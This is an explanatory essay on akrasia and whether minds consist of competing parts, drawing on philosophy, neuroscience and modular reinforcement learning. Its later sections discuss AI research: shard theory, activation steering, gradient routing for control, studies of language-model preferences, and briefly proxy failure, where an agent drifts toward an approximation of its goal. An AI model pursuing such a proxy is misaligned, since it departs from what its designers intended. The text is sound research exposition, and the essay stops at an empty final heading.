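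The philosopher Zina Ward objects that the theory also covers cases that aren't akrasia. Suppose someone sets off for a friend's party and absent-mindedly drives to work. Habit has controlled her behaviour against her plan, but she isn't weak-willed. We could require that the person be aware, at the time, that she is doing the worse thing. Habit would then explain only part of akrasia, because most drivers who notice such a mistake turn round, and the theory would have to explain why an akratic person doesn't.

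Neil Levy thinks that nobody acts against a judgement she is consciously making at that moment, and that we believe otherwise because we know our own minds poorly. On his account, a cue such as the sight of a bottle signals that the world is better than expected, and the brain can resolve the surprise by revising the judgement, so that drinking tonight now seems all right. Levy calls this idea speculative. It is also difficult to test, since the main evidence for clear-eyed akrasia is people's own reports, which he regards as unreliable.

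Ward's deeper worry is that Haas's solution may explain akrasia by making it no longer irrational. On Haas's view, weakness of will is a by-product of everyday decision-making. When Ruth's habit wins because it has the smaller variance, her brain is following a rule that usually works but has misjudged which controller is more accurate. A mistaken weather forecast has the same fault. Davidson thought Ruth was irrational because she knew which act her reasons favoured and did the other one anyway. Haas shows how that can happen in a brain with several controllers, but if Davidson is right about why it is irrational, comparing the controllers' variances doesn't explain the irrationality.

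## Do the competing parts have to be agents?

Ruth's habit of pouring wine depends on a stored number and involves no wishes that her planning lacks. Yet people often describe inner conflict as if someone else were involved, saying that part of them wanted to stay in bed or that a craving got the better of them. Some theorists take this almost literally. Others think it describes how a conflict feels, and that the conflict itself requires only thoughts that favor different actions.

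### Bidding for control

Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), one of a series of online essays, describes the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no simple hierarchy. Each can respond to what the others put in a shared mental workspace, which is roughly the contents of consciousness. Sotala's example is his own habit of looking at his phone when he is bored. One subagent detects boredom in the workspace and produces an intention to look at the phone. He resists for a while because he believes he had more ideas when he let his mind wander, then gives in.

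Sotala uses a model from neuroscience to explain how a contest between subagents ends. In the model, different brain systems send bids for or against an action to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, and a strong bid suppresses its rivals. In his example, someone is eating in a restaurant in Jurassic Park when two velociraptors come through the window. Until then, the hunger system's bids have suppressed the threat system's. The sight of the animals strengthens the threat system's bid until it suppresses hunger instead, and the diner runs.

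The brain also gives some bids more weight than others, because survival usually matters more than, say, creative exploration. The heaviest weights go to bids from protectors, a concept from Internal Family Systems therapy. A protector tries to prevent a repeat of something that once went very badly. In Sotala's invented example, Eric learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so a protector makes him say yes to every request. As an adult he takes on too much, and a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an excuse.

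Sotala uses this picture to explain why people sometimes fail to change a habit they think is bad. Usually they do change, as he would if someone showed him a quicker order for his daily chores. He thinks people get stuck when only some of their subagents are convinced. They have experienced the pleasure of junk food directly, but may have only read about the harm. A phone usually does less for a bored person than daydreaming but occasionally does much more, so some subagents may still favor it. A protector may also veto the change, or the person may be too busy to try it. He concludes, "Akrasia is subagent disagreement about what to do."

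Akrasia can't just be disagreement between subagents, because Ruth's motives can disagree about where to have lunch without any akrasia. For her to act against *her* judgement, one subagent's judgement has to count as hers, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over another. Sotala says that when a bad habit survives, the system's overall judgement is that it should. If so, the person as a whole has done what she thought best, which is close to Socrates' view that nobody acts against their own judgement.

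It is also doubtful that the phone habit is an agent. Sotala says he is drastically simplifying when he calls the neural pattern behind it a subagent. The pattern detects boredom and produces an intention, much as a thermostat detects cold and turns on the heating. The bidding would work the same way if the bids were just numbers.

Internal Family Systems treats its parts as agents more literally. Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Going On In IFS?* describes a session in which a therapist asks the client to look inside for the part that is sabotaging her relationship. She might find a snake called Sabby, who has been protecting her from heartbreak since her last breakup. The client is supposed to discover Sabby and learn whether Sabby accepts a bargain, without making up either one. This may help people, but it is weak evidence that Sabby existed before the session. People in dreams also say things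 the dreamer didn't decide, and we don't usually conclude that they have minds of their own.

### "Part of me" and "me"

The philosopher Jeff Sebo, in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, divides a person by situation. Suppose someone cares slightly more about her career than her family when she is at work, and slightly more about her family when she is at home. In Sebo's account, she has a work self and a family self, which have to get along because they share one life. They can do this by thinking of themselves as one person, "me", who values work and family equally. For example, her family self would like to leave the house at ten, but she leaves at nine because that is what "I" prefer.

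On this view, "me" is an average. Sebo calls it a centre of psychological gravity, adapting a phrase from Daniel Dennett. A physical centre of gravity helps us predict how an object will move, though there may be nothing at that point. Similarly, this woman can better predict and plan her behaviour if she thinks of herself as someone who values work and family equally, though there may be no moment when she values them exactly equally.

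One morning she thinks that she as a whole has most reason to leave at nine, but that the part of her now in control has most reason to leave at ten. She stays until ten. According to Sebo, she acts akratically, because she does what she judges best for her current self rather than for herself as a whole. If she also believes that the whole person is acting, she will feel irrational or compelled. Sebo thinks she is mistaken, because the whole person is an abstraction and her current self is the one who acts.

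On Davidson's account, an akratic person acts on only some of her reasons. For Sebo, the woman acts on all the reasons of the person she is that morning, which are only some of the reasons she has over her life as a whole. He concludes that akrasia is not always irrational. It would be odd for someone to buy a one-way ticket to California if she thought that her family should move there but that she herself had most reason to push for New York. Similarly, a current self that has rationally reached its own judgement should act on it.

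Usually, though, Sebo thinks a self should not have reached a separate judgement. A work self that wants a promotion may want even more to stay on good terms with the family self. It also has little reason to think it understands their shared life better than the family self does. So he still expects many akratic actions to be irrational or blameworthy.

The theory fits Ruth if her evening self has values of its own, but it fits Bratman's Sam less easily. He says it would be best not to drink, and nothing suggests that he also has a judgement about what is best for a drinking self. Sebo says that few people have an accurate view of how they think about themselves, so Sam may be making that judgement without realising it. That may be true, but allowing for unnoticed judgements makes the theory hard to refute. The theory also deals with selves that take turns, so it does not explain the struggle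 of someone who wants, at the same moment, to get up and to stay in bed.

### The pillow and the person getting up

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence, explains this struggle without subagents in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, a 2024 essay. His explanation relies on thoughts and their valence, which is how motivating or demotivating a thought is at the moment someone has it. The brain keeps motivating thoughts and discards demotivating ones. The idea of driving to the beach may be attractive, but it brings to mind sitting in traffic, which isn't, so the person stays at home. If a motivating thought survives, the brain starts working out how to make it come true.

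Some thoughts are self-reflective, meaning that the thinker appears in them. "Solve for x" is a thought about a sum, while "here I am at my desk, solving for x" is a thought about oneself. Byrnes uses this distinction to explain what happens when a man lies in bed saying that he wants to get up but can't, because the pillow is so soft. Two patterns are at work:

- Thoughts of himself getting up are motivating, and they are self-reflective.
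- Thoughts of how the pillow feels are also motivating, but they are about the pillow, and he doesn't appear in them.

Both patterns come from the same motivation system, and either can win. They feel different because of how people explain their own minds. Most people picture an inner source of decisions, which Byrnes calls the Active Self, and credit it with their motivating thoughts about themselves. So the man says that "I" want to get up. He has no motivating thought about himself staying in bed, so he experiences the urge to stay there as an outside force working against him. On holiday, he might also like the thought of himself staying in bed, and he would then say that he wanted a lie-in.

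Byrnes makes a similar point about dissociative identity disorder, in which a person seems to switch between several identities. He argues that the switching is closely related to ordinary changes of mood, whereas films show the identities fighting for control of one mind. A divided picture of oneself is therefore poor evidence of a divided motivation system, though it can affect behaviour by changing which thoughts bring others to mind. For example, someone with the disorder may make a promise as one identity and forget it as another.

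### Why the urge is a poor strategist

Each pattern starts its own planning. While the man thinks about the pillow, his brain looks for ways to stay there, such as finding reasons to believe that five more minutes won't matter. While he thinks about himself catching his train, it looks for ways to get up, such as moving one foot at a time or promising himself a caffe mocha if he reaches the station early.

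Promising himself a reward requires him to think about his own mind and how to manage it. The getting-up side can do this easily, because thoughts about himself getting up are attractive. But equally elaborate planning by the staying-in-bed side brings up the thought "myself staying in bed", which is unattractive, so the planning stops. In another of Byrnes's examples, someone trying to quit smoking wonders how to get a cigarette. He could drive to Jo's house, where the smell would help him overcome his commitment to quit. Thinking of the plan this way makes him picture himself breaking his commitment, so the plan loses its appeal. Quick plans with little self-reflection can still succeed, even if they take several steps.

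This explains why urges often seem strong but stupid, without assuming a clever self and a stupid one. But some people plan their lapses carefully. Ruth may phone round the shops for wine, and the smoker in Ainslie's theory takes long drives alone in the country. Byrnes would say that such people find the thought of themselves drinking or smoking attractive, at least for the moment. If their skilful planning is the only evidence for this, the explanation can't be tested. Researchers could get other evidence by prompting people at random moments during a temptation and asking whether they were thinking about themselves or about the thing they wanted. If Byrnes is right, people making elaborate plans to give in should mostly be having attractive thoughts about themselves.

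Davidson's tired toothbrusher shows another limit of Byrnes's account. He judges it better to stay in bed, but the thought of himself as someone who always brushes his teeth may motivate him more. If so, the account implies that he would feel he wanted to get up. It therefore explains which side of a conflict feels like "me", which need not be the side the person judges better. The two usually coincide, but akrasia depends on the person's judgement.

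### Willpower as held attention

If the man gets up by force of will, he seems to push against the pillow's pull as he would push a heavy desk. Byrnes thinks he is keeping one thought, "myself getting up", at the centre of his attention. While it stays there, the feeling of the pillow can't enter his awareness, and because the thought is motivating, his brain carries it out. He can't use the same method to stay in bed, because he would have to hold on to an unattractive thought about himself.

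Byrnes proposes that willpower sometimes fails because the brain has an innate drive against effortful attention. The more firmly a person holds a thought, the less motivating it becomes, by an amount that also depends on mood and tiredness.

Suppose the thought of getting up has a valence of 5, and the man has to hold it with a strength of 4 to keep out the feeling of the pillow. If each unit of strength lowers the valence by 1, the thought still has a valence of 1, so he keeps holding it and gets up. On a tired morning, each unit lowers the valence by 1.5, so holding the thought at strength 4 brings its valence to −1, and his brain drops it. Holding it at strength 2 would leave its valence at 2, but that is too weak to keep out the feeling of the pillow. That morning, any effort strong enough to keep the feeling out also makes the thought too unattractive to hold.

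Byrnes argues that such a drive would have been useful in evolution because stray thoughts are sometimes valuable, and someone who concentrates hard shuts them out. As in Ainslie's explanation of why suppression feels effortful, the drawback is losing what a person could otherwise have attended to. Byrnes rejects the idea that the drawback is energy use. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, and concentrating could add only a small fraction of that, whereas running might take 200 watts of mechanical power and produce 600 watts of heat.

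Byrnes presents this drive as a hypothesis. He suggests that the brainstem could receive a signal of how hard attention is working and lower valence accordingly. Researchers could in principle look for that signal, but he doesn't think anyone has done the experiment. His case for the rest of the account is mostly that it fits everyday experience. Since everyday experience also gave him the idea, the rest of the account needs independent tests too.

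### Can anyone resist their strongest desire?

Byrnes's example of the man in bed raises Sripada's puzzle about willpower again. If the man most wants to stay in bed, what could make him use willpower to get up? If he most wants to get up, he doesn't need willpower.

Sripada discusses two modest answers before offering his own. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith think people are saved by thoughts they don't deliberately summon. Frog and Toad, from a children's book, want more cookies, but they may find themselves picturing the cookies as lumps of fat. Alfred Mele thinks a person can do something small against his strongest desire while still acting on it. Ian, who is watching golf when he should be painting a shed, can tell himself to get up without taking his eyes off the television, and the command may shift the balance of his desires.

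Sripada thinks both answers leave out the hardest cases of willpower. For example, Mike has been terrified of dogs since a blond Labrador bit him as a child. At his boss's house, a large blond Labrador walks up and paws at his legs. For several minutes, Mike wants more than anything to run, but he stays on the sofa. He holds himself there, without starting to run and then stopping himself, and without waiting for a helpful thought.

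Of Sripada's two systems, emotional and deliberative, only the deliberative one can use willpower, and only its desires count for or against doing so. Mike's fear is strong, but it belongs to the emotional system, so it doesn't count in his decision whether to use willpower. A craving can still be too strong for willpower to overcome, or can lead someone to judge that resisting would be too unpleasant to be worth trying.

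This seems to let a weak desire beat a strong one. Sripada defends this possibility with the example of a forklift. A man who wants to raise a heavy load presses a button. The machine supplies the power to lift it, so his desire only has to be strong enough to make him press the button. Likewise, Mike's wish to make a good impression only has to be strong enough to trigger the brain systems that suppress his fear.

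Sripada's evidence comes from exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear until the fear weakens. He describes Paul, who fears heights, climbing down a fire escape from the top of a 20-storey building. Paul has learned to let himself feel the fear without acting on it. During such sessions the therapist aims to keep a patient's distress at about 70 to 80 out of 100, and Sripada infers that Paul's strongest desire throughout is to get away. But distress doesn't measure the strength of a desire. Paul may want even more to get rid of the phobia, which has already lost him his dream job.

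Sripada also points out that willpower seems to work in only one direction. People use it to support their judgement against a craving, and it would be comical for a dieter to use it to make herself eat cake against her judgement. He takes this as a sign that willpower belongs to the deliberative system alone. Byrnes's account predicts the same asymmetry without separate systems, because the dieter would find the thought of herself eating the cake unattractive. So the asymmetry doesn't show that the mind has separate systems.

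In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, Haas denies that anyone can resist their strongest desire. She starts from the three controllers in the brain and the rule that the most accurate one takes charge. She reads this as a winner-takes-all contest, in which the person does whatever the winning controller assigns the highest value and nothing remains that could resist it. Haas adds that Sripada has no rule for choosing between his two systems, so a dieter could in theory decide both to eat a slice of pie and to leave it, and try to do both at once.

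Haas replaces this power with control over desires that are *very* strong but not the strongest. People can use this control when tempted, and they use it better if they understand how their controllers compete. For example, Ruth could meet her friend in a café where she has never drunk wine. Her habit would have no record there to make it the most accurate controller, so her planning would be more likely to win.

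Haas's conclusion is better supported than her winner-takes-all rule. In the model of the pigeons that lost food by pecking, the innate urge and the learned values both continue to influence the choice. But the bird still usually takes the action with the highest score. If "strongest desire" means whatever wins this final contest, neither Mike nor anyone else can resist it.

Sripada uses "strength" differently, to mean how far a desire captures attention, makes its object appealing and inclines a person to act. Mike may well resist his strongest desire in that sense, so much of the disagreement is about the word. It is still a factual question whether a craving directly influences the decision to fight it at all. Sripada's theory requires that it doesn't. On Byrnes's account it might, because willpower is one more plan that has to be motivating overall. On that account, the man in bed never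 acts against his strongest current motive. He keeps out a thought that would have become his strongest motive if he had let it in, which fits Haas's substitute well.

### When is a part an agent?

These theories mean very different things by a part, so it helps to ask four questions about each one:

- **Goals:** does the part favour outcomes that the person's other parts do not?
- **Planning:** can it find a new way to its goal when the usual way is blocked?
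- **A model of the others:** does it act on what it expects the other parts to do?
- **Persistence:** does it keep its goal when nothing is prompting it?

One or two positive answers are not enough to make something an agent, since even a thermostat persists and has a goal of sorts. The table lists answers to the questions for the main parts covered so far, based on how their theorists describe them.

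| Part | Own goal | Plans | Models other parts | Persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving (Loewenstein) | Yes | No | No | Until it passes |
| Habit controller (Daw and colleagues) | No, it serves the same rewards as planning | No | No | Yes |
| Planner (Shefrin and Thaler) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short-run self (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) | Yes, today's pleasure | No | No | No |
| Interest (Ainslie) | Yes | Partly, through learned strategies | Partly | Yes |
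| Protector (Sotala) | Yes | Partly, through routines | Partly, by keeping painful memories hidden | Yes |
| Work self (Sebo) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pull of the pillow (Byrnes) | Yes, comfort | Briefly | No | No |

Only Shefrin and Thaler's planner and Sebo's work self meet all four criteria, because each has the abilities of a whole person. The work self is the woman when she is at work. Shefrin and Thaler gave their planner the foresight that people use when they plan. Davidson's objection to parts that are as complicated as the person applies to both. The parts with the best experimental support, such as hunger and the habits of rats, meet few of the criteria.

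It is harder to judge whether interests and protectors are agents. Ruth's interest in wine includes dropping in on a certain friend at eight, which could be planning or a habit that reward shaped over many evenings without any foresight. A new obstacle would be a better test. If the friend moves away and Ruth promptly finds another reason to be near an open bottle, that took planning. The planner could be the interest, or it could be Ruth, whose general ability to plan is serving the motive that has her attention.

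The same doubt arises when one motive seems to manipulate another. Sotala quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who was getting sleepy over a problem and imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. His anger kept him working for a while. Minsky thought an agency for Work had exploited Anger to stop Sleep. He thought such tricks were necessary because if one agency could simply switch off another, people would soon exhaust or starve themselves. On Byrnes's account, Minsky found the thought of himself working attractive, which set off a search for ways to keep working, and he knew his own temper well enough to find one. Both accounts fit the behaviour, but Minsky's would gain support if a part turned out to be making new plans while the person's attention was elsewhere.

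A person could be a coalition even if none of her parts is a full agent. Parts can compete if they have different, lasting goals, as Ainslie's interests do and a passing craving does not. Bargaining, including the kind in Richard Ngo's theory of coalitional agency, also requires each part to have some expectation of what the others will do. Ruth forms such an expectation at breakfast, when she pours the wine away because she knows she will want it at eight that evening. The foresight may belong to Ruth as a whole rather than to her concern for clear mornings, but pouring the wine away still protects that concern's influence over her evening.

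## Do artificial learners form competing parts, and does it help them?

Researchers can test whether separate parts help an artificial learner by giving the same needs to one learner that has them and another that doesn't. They can't rebuild Ruth without her interest in wine to see whether she would live better. Researchers can also train an artificial learner as a whole and then look inside it for parts that nobody planned.

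### Why an efficient brain might contain conflict

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) proved mathematically that the best possible design for a decision-making system with limited physical resources can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another. This can happen even if the system has a single purpose and selection acts only on the whole. Their result challenges the idea that natural selection should have removed inner conflict, which seems bound to make an animal do worse than one that decides as a whole.

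A simplified example shows how limited computation could have this effect. Suppose an animal's only purpose is to survive, and it gets ten yes-or-no signals about food and ten about predators. To respond correctly to every combination, it would have to distinguish 2^20 situations, or about a million. Its brain is too small for that, so one component reads the food signals and pushes the animal forward, another reads the predator signals and pushes it back, and the animal follows the stronger push. Each component has to distinguish only 1,024 situations. Someone who studied the first component alone would think its only goal was eating. This design makes the animal mishandle cases in which the two sets of signals have to be read together, such as a smell that means food in the open and a trap near a village.

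The proof shows that the best design can include conflict, but not that it usually does. If computation were unlimited, an undivided system could always do at least as well as a divided one, because it could copy all of the divided system's responses.

Livnat and Pippenger (2008), in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, concluded that for almost all behavioural tasks, and for a wide range of limits on computation, even the best possible decision-makers make systematic mistakes. A counting argument makes this plausible. Ten yes-or-no signals give 1,024 situations, and each may call for either of two responses, so there are 2^1024 possible tasks. But there are fewer than 2^300 ways to wire a network of 20 simple elements that each combine two signals. So for almost every task, no network of this size performs perfectly, and a network that gets a situation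 wrong will get it wrong every time. Such a mistake is akratic only if some other part of the system judges it to be a mistake.

### Conflict as a spare part

Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, give a different reason why evolution might favour a divided mind. They compare two designs, each with three modules. In the divided design, two advisory modules each recommend an action, and the third follows whichever recommendation is closer to its own. In the unitary design, all the modules connect to one another, and a single process chooses the action.

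Harmful mutations then build up over the generations. Every mutation changes what a unitary agent does, but damage to one adviser does a divided agent no harm as long as the other adviser and the third module are sound. If one adviser has two mutations and the other has one, at most two can affect the divided agent, while all three affect the unitary one. Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment the divided population grows faster in the long run, whatever the starting numbers. Many of its members have conflicting advisers, but hardly any behave differently as a result.

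They also consider a fluctuating environment, assuming that the unitary design responds more precisely to changes but uses more energy. The divided design does better if its precision is above a critical level. Here the conflict does affect behaviour. Different agents do different things, so a change that none of them notices doesn't ruin them all.

Bisin and Iantchev take their results as support for planner-doer models. But in the stable environment, both advisers do best by recommending the same action, and they disagree only because mutations have damaged one of them. Shefrin and Thaler's planner and doers would disagree even if neither were damaged. The unitary design's weakness also comes from the assumption that every mutation in it is harmful.

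### One module for each need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to test whether dividing a learner into parts helps it. Their artificial animal lived on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. It had four internal levels, comparable to the water and sugar in a body. These started at 0.5 and fell slightly with every step, and the ideal level was 5. The animal could see its levels and the three-by-three block of squares around it. It had one life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn where the resources were while it was running low on them.

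They built two kinds of learner, and both estimated how much future reward each possible move would bring. The undivided learner was one neural network with one reward, which depended on how much closer a step brought all four levels to 5. The divided learner had four smaller networks, one for each need. All four had the same input, but each received reward only for its own level. The divided learner added up the four estimates for each move and usually took the move with the highest total. Each learner had about 1.09 million adjustable connections.

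The table gives invented estimates for two of the needs.

| | Move north | Move east |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger module | 5 | 1 |
| Thirst module | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

The animal goes north. Once it has eaten, the hunger module's estimates might fall to 2 and 0. The totals would then be 2 and 3, so the animal would go east to drink.

Learners of this kind normally need a period of random moves at the start, or they settle on the first thing that works. The undivided learner did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The divided learner matched or beat the best undivided ones with hardly any random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules explore for one another. When hunger sends the animal north, the thirst module learns about squares it would never have chosen.

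Halfway through the animal's life, the researchers fixed one of its levels at 20, far above anything it had experienced. This disturbed the undivided learner's control of its other three levels, and it didn't clearly recover. The divided learner kept its other levels steady. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023) reports similar advantages in various simulated environments, and that modular agents coped well as the number of needs grew. It attributes these advantages to the agents exploring without prompting and representing their needs more efficiently.

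The 2022 comparison favored the undivided learner in one respect, because the researchers tuned that learner's discount factor and then used the same value for the divided one. But the two learners were rewarded differently for reducing their drives. The undivided learner's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of its shortfalls, while each module's drive was the square of its own shortfall. Suppose one level is short by 4 and another by 3. Improving the worse one by 1 earns the undivided learner 5.6, and improving the other by 1 earns it 1.9. The modules earn 7 and 5 for the same improvements. The undivided learner therefore had a much stronger incentive to concentrate on its worst need, which may explain some of the difference between the learners.

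Each module keeps its own goal, but the modules can't plan around one another. Dulberg and colleagues hope that such simulations will eventually explain psychological conflict and how people resolve it. Their simulated animal has competing needs, as people do, but it has no judgement about which need should win apart from the total that decides what it does, so it can't be akratic.

Division might also protect against proxy failure, in which an agent pursues an approximation of its target and drifts away from the target, as when a student studies only for grades. Kurth-Nelson (2024) argues in a commentary that a diverse and changing pool of agents limits the damage. This seems reasonable, since when parts follow different approximations, one part's error needn't be the error of the whole. But it helps only if the parts that go wrong don't become the most influential.

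### Ten times as thirsty

The divided learner's method of choosing depends on its modules using the same scale. If we multiply all the thirst module's rewards by ten, its estimates become 0 and 30, the totals become 5 and 31, and the animal in the table now goes east. Yet the thirst module on its own would behave as before, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best. We therefore can't tell from how the module behaves on its own whether its rewards should be ten times larger.

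Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that this is a general problem. Many modular designs assume that all the modules are working towards one goal, so it makes sense to compare their numbers. In real problems, the modules' goals often conflict. Bhat and colleagues used voting theory to prove that methods designed for a single goal can't be satisfactorily extended to conflicting goals. The best-known result in that theory is Kenneth Arrow's, that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of modest conditions, such as following a unanimous preference and not letting one voter decide everything. Bhat and colleagues propose treating the choice between modules as a scheduling problem, in which the designer states explicitly how the goals trade off.

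Dulberg's team avoided the difficulty by giving all four needs the same starting level, target and reward formula. A brain might avoid part of it in a similar way. An animal whose genome made thirst signals far too weak compared with hunger signals would die of thirst, so natural selection would tend to keep innate drives on a workable common scale. It has had much less chance to set the scale for goals that people learn, such as writing a novel or keeping a resolution.

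### The donkey between food and water

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars identified another fault in modular learners and showed how to repair it. Each module normally learns as though it will control the animal from the next step onwards. Suppose food on the left is worth 10 to the hunger module, water on the right is worth 10 to the thirst module, and the animal can have only one. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, each module values waiting at 9, because its estimate assumes that the animal will collect that module's reward after a single wait.

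| | Go left | Wait | Go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger module | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Thirst module | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 18 | 10 |

The animal waits, and because the same calculation applies at the next step, it keeps waiting, like the donkey that starves between two bales of hay. Each module's preference is sensible, but together they produce a result that is bad for both.

In Russell and Zimdars's remedy, each module learns from what the animal actually does next, instead of from what the module would have done. While the animal keeps waiting, neither module gets any reward, so their estimates for waiting fall. Once the two estimates add up to less than 10, the animal goes to one side. Russell and Zimdars showed that if the modules learn this way, and their rewards add up to the whole animal's reward, the animal can learn the best overall policy. Dulberg's modules appear to have learned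 in the ordinary, overoptimistic way without getting stuck, perhaps because the needs kept changing and ties didn't last.

This answers only part of the problem that Bhat and colleagues raised, because adding up the modules' rewards already assumes a common scale. If the modules share a scale and a discount rate, the animal behaves like a unified maximiser of the total, and the separate modules are just a convenient way of organising one learner's work. (This doesn't hold when discount rates differ, as the hyperbola built from many steady discounters showed.) Some later designs add an arbitrator, which learns which module to follow and has its own reward, but this only moves the single goal up to the arbitrator.

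### Motives from reward alone

Programmers built the modules into all these learners. *Selection processes for subagents*, an online post, discusses what training or selection might produce such parts without anyone intending it. This matters partly because human values may work like a market of subagents, in which case an AI that learned them might contain several maximisers too.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's answer, in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), starts from the claim that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. In their view, those computations make up the learner's motives, and by default the learner does not come to want reward itself.

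Suppose a baby grabs a pouch of juice it can see and tastes something sweet. The reward strengthens the link in its brain between seeing juice and reaching for it. Over time, similar rewards strengthen other responses, such as turning round when the baby knows there is juice behind it. Pope and Turner call this cluster of responses a shard. Once the child can plan, the shard makes plans that lead to juice more attractive. Other rewards produce other shards, such as one for being near a parent or one for playing with friends, and each is active mainly in situations like those in which it formed. The child's behaviour depends on which shards the situation activates and how strongly they favour each plan.

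A shard is close to what Ainslie calls an interest, though Pope and Turner put more weight on the situation that activates it and Ainslie puts more on bargaining over time. Under shard theory, the open bottle would activate Ruth's wine shard, while her concern for tomorrow's meeting, formed mostly at work, would be less active in her friend's kitchen. Like most theories that explain behaviour by adding motives, shard theory can describe almost any lapse after the event. Testing it requires finding the motives in a learner independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain.

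### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied a neural network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes on a screen. During training, the network received reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in or near the top right corner. When Turner's team put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty corner.

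The mouse's choice depended partly on how close the cheese was to the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The closer it was, the more likely the mouse was to go for it. Turner and colleagues then looked inside the network and found 11 channels, small maps of activity, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing the activity in these channels, they could sometimes send the mouse to a place they chose. They also recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, then subtracted the difference from the network's activity while the mouse was running. The mouse now mostly behaved as if there were no cheese, but it could still find its way to the corner.

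This goes further than watching behaviour, because researchers could weaken one attraction and leave the other largely intact. Both attractions also came from a single reward, as shard theory says they could. But a simpler explanation is that the cheese was always near the corner during training, so the reward could not teach the network which to aim for. More varied training might have left only the attraction to cheese. The network could also be choosing between cheese and corner with a fixed formula that weighs each target against its distance, which a unified maximiser could use too. So the network had separable motives, but the experiment doesn't show that it was a coalition.

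Turner and others soon applied the same subtraction to language models. In GPT-2-XL, they took the difference between the model's internal activity for the words "Love" and "Hate" and added it while the model was writing, which made the text more affectionate. Researchers now often use this technique, called activation steering. It shows that a model represents some themes and attitudes in a form that people can strengthen or weaken, though the model need not have a lasting motive behind each one. Turner and his colleagues have since worked on gradient routing, a training method that confines particular behaviours to chosen regions of a network. If dividing a learner into parts proves useful, the main reason may be that it makes the learner easier for people to control.

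### Do larger language models have more consistent preferences?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have something like a single ranking of outcomes. They described hundreds of possible states of the world and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a score to every outcome and checked how well the scores predicted the answers. A model's answers can vary in this kind of fit, but it should choose the higher-scoring outcome in a pair more often than the other.

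The larger, more capable models had clearer preferences. They were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a single set of scores predicted their answers better. Complete and consistent rankings are two of the three marks of a unified maximiser. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

These tests don't establish the third mark, stability. Mazeika's team also asked models to choose between money sooner and money later, and found that a hyperbolic curve fitted the large models' answers better than an exponential one. A chooser that discounts this way can rank its options consistently at any one moment and still reverse the ranking as a reward gets closer. A bundle of competing motives with fixed weights, like the dozen imagined for Ruth earlier, would also pass the tests.

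Critics doubt that answers to such questions reveal preferences at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined a related method, surveying models about cultural values. The values a model appeared to hold varied greatly with how the questions were presented, and its position on one set of issues poorly predicted its position on others. Forcing a choice adds to the problem, because a model with no view about two outcomes must still name one, and many weak tendencies of this kind can add up to a neat ranking.

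Neither side has settled the matter. Consistency rises regularly with a model's ability, which would not happen if the answers were pure noise. But a more capable model is also better at guessing what a sensible person would say, and sensible people answer fairly consistently. A more convincing test would put the model in situations where it has to act on its ranking and has some reason not to.

### Long tasks and inconsistent errors

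In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) asked whether a failing model is consistently pursuing the wrong result or behaving erratically. They gave models the same task many times and split the average error into bias, the error of the typical answer, and variance, a measure of how widely the answers scatter. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

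Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 14. Its squared error is 16, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A second model answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average squared error is also 16, but its answers average 10, so all the error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

In tests that included science questions and programming tasks, failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues expect that as models take on longer and harder tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

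These results need not contradict Mazeika's, because the two studies measure different things. Mazeika's models gave short answers about what they preferred, whereas Hägele's carried out tasks, in which a small random slip early on can change everything that follows. Incoherence is also the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If a small model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, its incoherence is 0.2. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has an incoherence of 0.67, although both its bias and its variance are lower.

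High incoherence is not evidence of competing parts either, since one goal combined with random errors would also produce it. A person with a severe inner conflict can also be perfectly coherent in this sense. If Ruth resolves every morning not to drink and drinks every evening, her error is all bias. A better sign of competing parts would be errors that vary predictably with the situation, as people's choice of snacks did with hunger.

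### How brain-like are these learners?

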